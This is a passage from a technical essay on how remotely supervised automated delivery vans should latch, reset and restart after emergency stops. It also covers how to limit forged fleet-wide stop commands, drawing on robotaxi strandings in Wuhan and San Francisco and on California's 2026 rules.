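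The trees assign no probabilities to the branches, so they show which decisions can arise and not how often. The study also covers only privately used cars, and Kröger and Brettin expect fleets to bring further problems. Its findings are still useful for the van, because the person deciding whether to move it faces the same choice. The operator can return the vehicle to traffic, leave it where it is or make it "limp" to a better place. Moving it has its own dangers:

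- the link may fail halfway and leave the vehicle in a worse position;
- a damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane;
- other drivers may have got used to a stationary vehicle and not expect it to move.

Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle perhaps shouldn't drive where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable position. Applied strictly, this would keep the van off any road with a level crossing or a tunnel. The stop controller's 20 m allowance is a less restrictive solution for crossings.

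They also point out that an operator inspecting a stationary vehicle remotely usually relies mainly on the vehicle's own sensors. If those sensors cannot see under the van, neither can the operator, however well trained.

### How other designs release a stop

Robotaxi companies have had to decide who can release a stop that a passenger has ordered. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that the vehicle look for an immediately available place outside the traffic lane and, if there is none, stop in its path. The vehicle could then stay there with its hazard lights on until, for example, the fleet operator authorised it to continue. A vehicle that might stand for a long time should be able to stay still even if it loses power.

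The group left open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop they have started. Cancelling would help someone who pressed the button by mistake in fast traffic, but it would also let an attacker in the car undo a victim's call for help. The group suggested a button that needs two motions to deter misuse, which would break ISO's single-action rule for machines.

A second industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published recommendations a year later. Its director, Edward Straub, described them in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Once the vehicle has completed a stop requested by a passenger, "fleet operations may restart the vehicle". Straub's summary does not say what staff must check before restarting it. If the passenger pressed the button because of a fire or an assault, a restart could set the vehicle moving with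 the passenger still in danger.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s and required two kinds of remote stop. A "pause" held a vehicle that could later continue, while a "disable" shut it down. Having both lets officials hold a healthy vehicle for a minute without sending someone to it. But the official has to choose the right command under pressure, so the van should choose instead, based on why it stopped.

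Autoware, an open-source driving system, keeps an external emergency stop in force until a separate command clears it. With the runstop button on the AutoRally model trucks, one "go" message cancels a stop. That is convenient on a test track where the operator can see the truck, but on a networked vehicle it would let a single forged message release the stop.

### A set of states for the van

A design with four states can combine these ideas. In *running*, the van drives normally. In *held stop*, it stands still for a reason that its own systems can monitor, such as a pedestrian on a crossing or a lost link. In *latched stop*, it stands still until someone resets it. A reset takes it to *ready*, where it stays stationary with its parking brake on until a separate restart command sets it moving.

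All remote emergency stops latch, whether the command was "stop now" or "stop when safe". A stop also latches if the van detects a collision, or if the stop controller had to brake because the ADS did not carry out the command. The controller, not the ADS, stores the latched state and controls the relay that powers the motor.

The table lists who can switch the van from one state to another. The times, distances and numbers of people are design choices that the operator should test. An "authenticated" command is recent and carries valid proof of its origin. For resets and moves, each supervisor's personal security key creates the proof, so an intruder on the server cannot forge it.

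| Transition | Who may cause it | Proof | Checks on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to held stop | The ADS or the stop controller | None | None |
| Held stop to running, after an obstacle | The ADS | None | The path has been clear for 2 s without interruption, and everyone who was near the van is accounted for |
| Held stop to running, after a lost link | One supervisor | Authenticated restart command | The link has been steady for 10 s and the path is clear |
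| Running or held stop to latched stop | A supervisor, the collision sensor or the stop controller | Authenticated command if it comes over the network, otherwise none | None that delays the stop, apart from the allowance at crossings |
| Latched stop to ready, no sign of contact | Two supervisors who have checked the live pictures and the recording | Two authenticated resets that name the stop | Brakes, steering, sensors and link pass a test |
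| Latched stop to ready, after possible contact or if the ADS disobeyed | A trained person at the van, then a supervisor within 60 s | A physical key at the van and an authenticated reset | The same test, after the person has looked underneath |
| Ready to running | One supervisor | New authenticated restart command | The path and the area around the van are clear |
| Ready to latched stop | Anyone who may stop the van, or a 60 s timer | As for any stop | None |

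If several stops are in force, each needs its own reset. Suppose one supervisor resets stop 58,213 just as a colleague sends stop 58,214 because a child has run up to the van. The reset clears only the earlier stop, and the van stays latched. This is the networked version of ISO's rule that workers must reset every pressed button.

Separating the reset from the restart achieves little if the supervisor clicks twice on the same screen. In a factory, the person may have to walk from one control to another and may notice a problem on the way. The van's supervisor should also get new information between the two commands. After the reset, the van spends ten seconds testing its brakes and sensors and sends new pictures from all sides. The restart button stays inactive until the van has done both.

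The 60-second timer keeps a reset van from waiting indefinitely for a restart. Without it, a supervisor could reset the van, take a phone call and restart it ten minutes later based on an inspection that is no longer valid.

Requiring two supervisors for each reset is practical at the rates assumed earlier. With ten false stops and one genuine stop a day, and three minutes for each reset, resets take 66 minutes of supervisors' time a day. The requirement is harder to meet at night, when only one supervisor may be on duty. The operator can then use someone at another site as the second supervisor, provided that this person sees the pictures and doesn't just approve whatever the colleague asks for.

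ISO's instruction to find the reason for a stop before resetting it leaves a gap, because a false stop may have no reason to find. The supervisors need a fixed list of checks after which they may reset the van even if the cause is still unknown. They might review the last 30 seconds of video, the collision sensor and the views from all sides, and question whoever sent the command. If any picture is missing or too dark, someone has to go to the van.

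### Moving the van without releasing it

A latched van on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend may need to move before anyone can complete a reset. The Waymo taxi in San Diego had to reverse off the tracks through a barrier. The state machine therefore allows one short move out of danger. The van then latches again, and the original stop still needs a reset.

One supervisor can order the move alone, because waiting for a second could take too long. The supervisor picks an end point up to 20 m away and holds down a button while the van drives there at no more than 10 km/h. The 20 m limit is enough to clear the crossing in the earlier example, where the van has to travel 16 m. At 10 km/h, that takes just under six seconds. The van flashes its hazard lights and sounds a warning for two seconds before it moves, since other drivers may not expect it to.

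If the supervisor lets go of the control or the link fails, the van stops after about 2.5 m, including 1.4 m travelled during the half-second timeout. On a crossing or a tram track, it instead continues to the end point if its path is clear, because stopping halfway would be worse. The van's own obstacle detection can still stop it at any time.

The controller refuses the move in three situations:

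- The van has detected contact with a person or may have done so, and nobody at the vehicle has looked underneath.
- The steering or brakes have failed their test, so the van might swerve into the next lane.
- The ADS disobeyed the original stop, in which case it cannot be trusted to drive even 20 m.

The controller also allows only one such move per stop. A second move needs two supervisors, as a reset does. Otherwise, an intruder could drive the van any distance in 20 m steps without resetting it.

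The hardest case is a van that has hit someone on a level crossing. The rule against moving keeps the van from dragging the person, but a train may be coming, and no on-board rule can resolve this well. The quickest useful action may be to call the railway to stop the trains, so the supervisor's screen should show the emergency number for each crossing on the route. A bystander could also help the supervisor decide by looking under the van and reporting by phone. The controller should still accept an override only from two supervisors, and the van should record the override.

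### Running incidents through the states

A thief uses a supervisor's stolen login to send a forged stop command while the van is on a through road. The command has valid proof of origin, so the van brakes in its lane and the stop latches. The login's owner sees the alert and says they didn't send the command. The supervisors still treat the stop as genuine until they have checked the pictures, because a colleague might have seen a real danger and sent the stop from the wrong account.

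They find no sign of contact. After a minute, one of them moves the van 15 m to the kerb, and after three minutes they have reset and restarted it. At ten cars a minute, ten cars pass the van while it is stopped in the lane, compared with 400 when a technician takes 40 minutes to reset it. To keep the van stationary for a ten-hour day, the thief would need about 200 forged stops, compared with 15 when every reset takes 40 minutes. The operator would block the stolen login long before that and assign the van to a colleague so that someone can still stop it.

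If the forged stop causes a rear-end collision, the van registers an impact and waits for a person on site. An attacker who sends the command when a car is close behind can therefore still block the lane for 40 minutes.

An attacker may try to release a van whose emergency stop latched after it hit a cyclist. A reset forged by radio fails because it has no valid proof of authorization. A recorded reset fails because it carries the identifier of a different stop. A thief with one supervisor's login and security key can send one valid reset, but because the van registered contact, it stays stopped until someone also turns a key at the vehicle.

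If the attacker has an accomplice at the van with a key, the reset succeeds, and the attacker can then send a restart. The ADS may still keep the van stopped if it can detect the cyclist, but it probably can't if the cyclist is under the van. A sensor there would help and would also let supervisors reset some vans remotely after minor bumps, although dirt or snow could block it.

The attacker can also jam the link so that no genuine reset arrives, which leaves the van latched until a technician comes. The technician should be able to switch off the automated system with the physical key and drive or tow the van away without a network. Otherwise, the van could be stuck there until the jammer's battery runs out.

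An automated van knocks down a pedestrian at low speed, who ends up underneath it, and the collision sensor registers the impact. The stop latches immediately, without needing a network connection, and the automated driving system is not allowed to pull over. A tram is waiting behind and the front camera shows an empty road, so the supervisor orders a short move, but the controller rejects the command. A paramedic looks under the van, finds the pedestrian and disconnects the motor with the isolating switch before reaching underneath. Nobody can reset the van remotely while the motor is disconnected.

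Whether the stop latches depends partly on the collision sensor. Suppose the van brakes for a pedestrian, stops and then rolls forward slightly, and the pedestrian falls under the bumper without triggering the sensor. The van is then only in a held stop, and because its cameras no longer show anyone in front, the path counts as clear after two seconds. The table therefore also requires the van to account for everyone who was near it. If a person disappears within about 2 m of the van and it has not detected them walking away, the held stop becomes a latched one.

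This rule will produce false alarms, because people also disappear behind parked cars and into doorways. If each van had one false alarm every 100 hours, the fleet would latch 100 times a day, and the resets would take ten hours of staff time. Supervisors could clear most of these stops by finding the person in another camera's recording. If they can't find the person, someone has to look under the van.

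## Limiting a command that can stop the whole fleet

The release procedure suits a fleet with about eleven remote stops a day. A single command to every van could latch 1,000 stops in half a minute, and the same few supervisors and technicians would have to clear them all.

Operators still want a command that can stop the whole fleet. Engineers may discover late in the afternoon that the latest software misses cyclists at dusk. A fire may close a district with a dozen vans in it. The operator may suspect that an intruder has altered the software on some vans but not know which ones. A supervisor who needs three seconds to stop each van would take 50 minutes to stop 1,000.

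A command that can stop the whole fleet is also the most valuable one to forge. Suppose 600 vans are moving at 50 km/h and one in ten has a car less than 34 m behind it. A forged "stop now" would make every van brake at 6.5 m/s², and up to 60 of the drivers behind them could hit the van ahead if they take 1.5 seconds to react. With 600 vans on the road, some are always where a sudden stop is dangerous, so the attacker doesn't have to follow a van or wait for the right moment.

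### Three mass strandings

None of the incidents described here involved a forged command that stopped a whole fleet of driverless vehicles. The closest evidence comes from three mass strandings that were not attacks.

The closest match to a fleet-wide stop happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* reports that some stopped on elevated expressways. The police blamed a "system failure" without saying what had failed. Customer service staff mentioned network abnormalities, but EVMagz noted that Baidu had not yet given an official cause.

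Clearing the cars took until the early hours for other reasons. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the SOS buttons in the cars failed and the hotlines were busy, so some passengers called the police. Officers and company staff then went from car to car, helping passengers out and towing the cars away. Apparently nobody could restart the cars remotely. Several rear-end collisions followed the stops, but the police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to an officer's account in GDN Online.

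On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that their requests created a backlog. The dark lights and the confirmation rule made cars stop, and the backlog prolonged the stops.

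The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The company had about 70 remote assistants, according to testimony at a city hearing in March 2026. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

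The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. In at least 63 cases, about 4% of the stops, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

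Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company's protocol was to take riders to their destinations first. Koopman's criticism supports having a fleet-wide command, but these cars were already stopping too readily, and the command he wanted would have kept them from starting new trips.

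The third stranding followed the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. The published counts differ, and none is official:

- ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, mentions at least a dozen stationary Waymos on video.
- KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck for hours in the only parking area for the show.
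- Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, writes of dozens stalled in the gridlock.

Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures trapped the cars, and some then ran out of charge. Witnesses saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Robotaxis blocked traffic lanes and key streets, city shuttle buses sat in the gridlock, and one resident reported spending two hours in it. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to remove the robotaxis, because the jam kept recovery crews out and no remote command can move a car with a flat battery.

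### How long it takes to clear the streets

Suppose a forged command latches 200 vans, and a technician has to spend 20 minutes at each. Ten crews would need almost seven hours, excluding travel. If each crew also drives for ten minutes between vans, the job takes ten hours. If the command latches all 1,000 vans, the same ten crews would need 33 hours, excluding travel.

Twenty minutes may be optimistic, since Futurism, citing Fast Company, reports that phone calls alone from San Francisco's traffic centre to Waymo about stopped cars have averaged about that long.

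Remote release is much faster. The van's rules require two supervisors for each reset, which takes about three minutes, so five pairs can clear 200 vans in two hours. If 20 of the vans registered a bump and need a visit, ten crews can handle them in 40 minutes plus travel. A company with 70 trained people could form 35 pairs and finish the remote resets in 18 minutes, so the number of people on call matters as much in a mass stop as the vehicle's design.

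A key that releases all 200 vans at once would be dangerous if stolen, though the operator will be tempted to create one. A thief could use it to undo a genuine recall and put 200 vans that fail to detect cyclists back into traffic. If a van's stop controller accepted the group release without an inspection, the thief could also release a van with someone underneath it.

A safer arrangement keeps a separate reset for each van and makes each reset faster. Software can show supervisors the vans blocking a junction or a fire station first. Each supervisor's security key should require a touch for every reset, so that an intruder on the supervisor's computer cannot sign 200 resets while the key is plugged in. Vans that detected contact or did not follow the stop command still need a person on site, whoever holds the keys.

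### Smaller commands for most emergencies

Most fleet-wide problems don't require every van to brake. The table gives one possible set of group commands, which omits "stop now". Danger near a van is a reason to stop that van, which a supervisor can still do alone.

| Group command | Who must approve it | What the vans do | Result of a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new trips | One supervisor | Finish the current delivery and return to the depot | Late parcels |
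| Leave an area and keep out | One supervisor | Drive out, or stop when safe if the way is blocked | Detours and missed deliveries |
| Stop when safe, up to 20 vans | One supervisor | Stop within 150 m and latch | 12 minutes of resets for five pairs |
| Stop when safe, more than 20 vans | Two people | The same, in stages | Up to ten hours of resets for five pairs |

A fleet-wide "stop now" would cause many of the collisions it is meant to prevent, and anyone who forged it could cause them at will. Without it, however, a van whose driving computer is controlled by an intruder can take nearly 13 seconds to stop after "stop when safe", which is long enough to hit someone.

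A command can also carry conditions, such as "software version 8.2, north of the river, moving". Each van checks whether it meets them, and the proof of origin covers the conditions so that nobody can widen them in transit. This may reduce a stop from 1,000 vans to 40. However, choosing the conditions takes time in a real emergency, and a wrong choice leaves dangerous vans on the road. For example, if version 8.1 has the same fault, vans running it keep driving until someone notices. The operator should prepare conditions for common groups in advance and include any version that might be affected. A van with falsified position data may also wrongly calculate that it is outside the area, so conditions based on location are a poor choice when the operator suspects an intrusion.

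### Keys and second approvals

Each van has its own key, so a thief who takes one van apart cannot forge commands to the other 999. To stop the whole fleet, the server has to send 1,000 messages instead of one, but at 200 bytes each they take less than a fifth of a second to send over a connection of 10 megabits per second.

Separate keys don't help against an intruder on the server, who can use all of them. For group stops, each van's stop controller should require signatures from two people's security keys, which the server doesn't hold. The intruder could still send 1,000 individual stops. To prevent that, a separate signing device should hold the van keys, count the stops and require a second approval after 20 in one minute. With eleven remote stops on an ordinary day, staff would almost never reach that limit by chance. They might reach it after an earthquake, and the twenty-first van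 would then wait for a colleague's approval.

The harm done by waiting for a second approval depends on how often crashes are happening. Suppose a software fault causes one serious crash per 10,000 hours of driving. With 1,000 vans on the road, that is one crash every ten hours, so taking a minute to find a second person adds a 1 in 600 chance of another crash. If an intruder is causing a crash every ten seconds, six more happen in that minute.

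One supervisor should be able to stop the first 20 vans while a second person is still reading the alert, but stopping the rest should require the second person's approval. Letting the whole command proceed if nobody objected within a minute would be quicker, but a thief with one login and its security key could then stop the whole fleet by waiting until the control room was nearly empty.

### Stopping in stages

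A large stop can happen in stages, with 20 vans stopping first, 200 more after 30 seconds and the rest 30 seconds later. If the first vans stop in bad places, or a supervisor recognises the command as false, someone can cancel the remaining stages. Each van's stop controller should enforce the delay itself, because an intruder could remove a delay that exists only on the server.

The last group starts its stop a minute late and, at 50 km/h, travels another 830 m in that time. The operator can reduce the harm by putting the vans in the greatest danger into the first group. When all the vans are equally dangerous, as after an intrusion, the two people who approve the stop should be able to shorten the stages to a few seconds.

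An attacker can also misuse the cancel command. With a stolen login, an attacker could repeatedly delay a genuine stop, so the vans should accept only one cancellation from each person for the same emergency. A cancellation should never release a van that has already stopped. If jamming blocks the cancellation, the van stops.

### Keeping the vans out of one another's way

Two hundred vans parked in a row, at 8 m of kerb each, would fill 1.6 km of street. The president of San Francisco's firefighters' union told KQED that robotaxis travel in a line, and when the first doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the power cut, and argues that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

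The server can reserve a different stopping place for each van during normal driving and update the reservation every few seconds. No two vans would stop opposite each other in a narrow street, and none would stop on the approach to a fire station. If the server fails or becomes untrustworthy, each van still has its last reservation.

Good stopping places are often more than 150 m away. At 30 km/h, a van takes two minutes to reach a bay 1 km away, and the original danger continues during that time. That delay is acceptable for a recall over a minor fault, but not when vans are failing to detect people. The vans also need enough charge to wait and then drive away. Keeping this reserve shortens their working day, but without it they could need towing after a stop of several hours, as happened on 4 July.

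### Stopping the control centre

If an intruder takes over the control centre, the operator can't rely on it to stop the vans. The simplest remedy is a switch outside the centre that cuts its connection to the fleet. The vans then stop receiving permission to move and follow their normal schedule for a lost link, which brings them to rest within about 50 seconds and 440 m.

Anyone who can crash the control centre can therefore stop the whole fleet without forging a message. The operator needs a second centre at another site, with its own keys and network connection, that can take over issuing the permissions. The second centre has 30 seconds to do this before the vans begin looking for a place to stop. It can then tell the vans to reject the first centre's keys and either return to the depot or stop.

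Cutting off the main centre in a real emergency also means its supervisors lose their camera feeds, perhaps while one of them is dealing with a person under a van. If the second centre isn't ready, crews may have to visit every van. The second centre also needs its own trained staff and its own set of keys, which could be stolen, and its team will probably be slow if it practises only once a year.

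### What authorities can demand now

California has gone furthest in letting officials direct a fleet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced its rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can send a manufacturer an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area within two minutes. The emergency-response part of the rules has applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

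The announcement says that vehicles inside the zone must exit. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) shows that, after objections, the department changed the definition of such a zone to match state law, which requires the manufacturer to direct its vehicles to leave. A company whose cars are stuck in a jam has arguably complied once it has told them to leave, although it may still face permit restrictions if they stay.

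A forger could also try to send such a message. Two minutes is enough to call the issuing agency back on a known number. An operator that doesn't want to lose that time can tell the vans to leave at once, then cancel the order if the agency knows nothing about the message.

The rules also require an emergency telephone line that remote staff answer within 30 seconds. They must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies must also report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, and whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at the same time. These reports should eventually give better figures on mass strandings than news videos do. Legal analysts at Inside Global Tech warn that federal law may override some design requirements, such as the one for a two-way voice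 device.

For slower problems, the department can restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or speed. It used this kind of power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from California's freeways, after three robotaxis entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Restrictions imposed after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

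Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, and Hogan described the California ban as still in place on 21 November. Such an order needs no emergency-stop command, because the company can plan routes that avoid freeways. The order took days, which is far too slow for a fire but reasonable for a recurring fault.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving is not yet in force, so it gives authorities no additional power. It also concerns what manufacturers must demonstrate about their vehicles, so the power to direct a fleet on a particular occasion would normally have to come from national or state law.

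### A stop command for the police

The best argument for giving police their own command is that an officer on the scene may see the danger before anyone in the control room. A van heading for a fallen power line at 50 km/h travels 417 m in the 30 seconds that California allows for answering the phone. The phone line can also fail in an emergency. During the power cut, San Francisco's mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about a robotaxi that was blocking a fire engine. He sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

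But in that case the fire engine needed the car to move. Most of the trouble in all three strandings also came from cars that needed to move, so a police stop command would not have helped. Giving police that command would also give criminals thousands more logins or devices to steal. In a robotaxi, it would let an officer hold a passenger without approaching the car, which raises legal questions that don't arise with a parcel van.

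A command limited to one vehicle near the officer would carry much less risk than a fleet-wide one. It could trigger "stop when safe" and alert the operator, who would handle the release. Officers can already stop a nearby van with a hand signal if the van recognises them, so the command would mainly help when it doesn't. Whether that justifies the extra devices depends on how often operators miss the 30-second limit.

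Only the operator should be able to stop the whole fleet, because a police officer at one junction cannot see where the other 999 vans would stop. Police have a stronger case for being able to move a stopped vehicle. California's rules already allow this by giving first responders access to a manual override, which works even when the operator doesn't answer.
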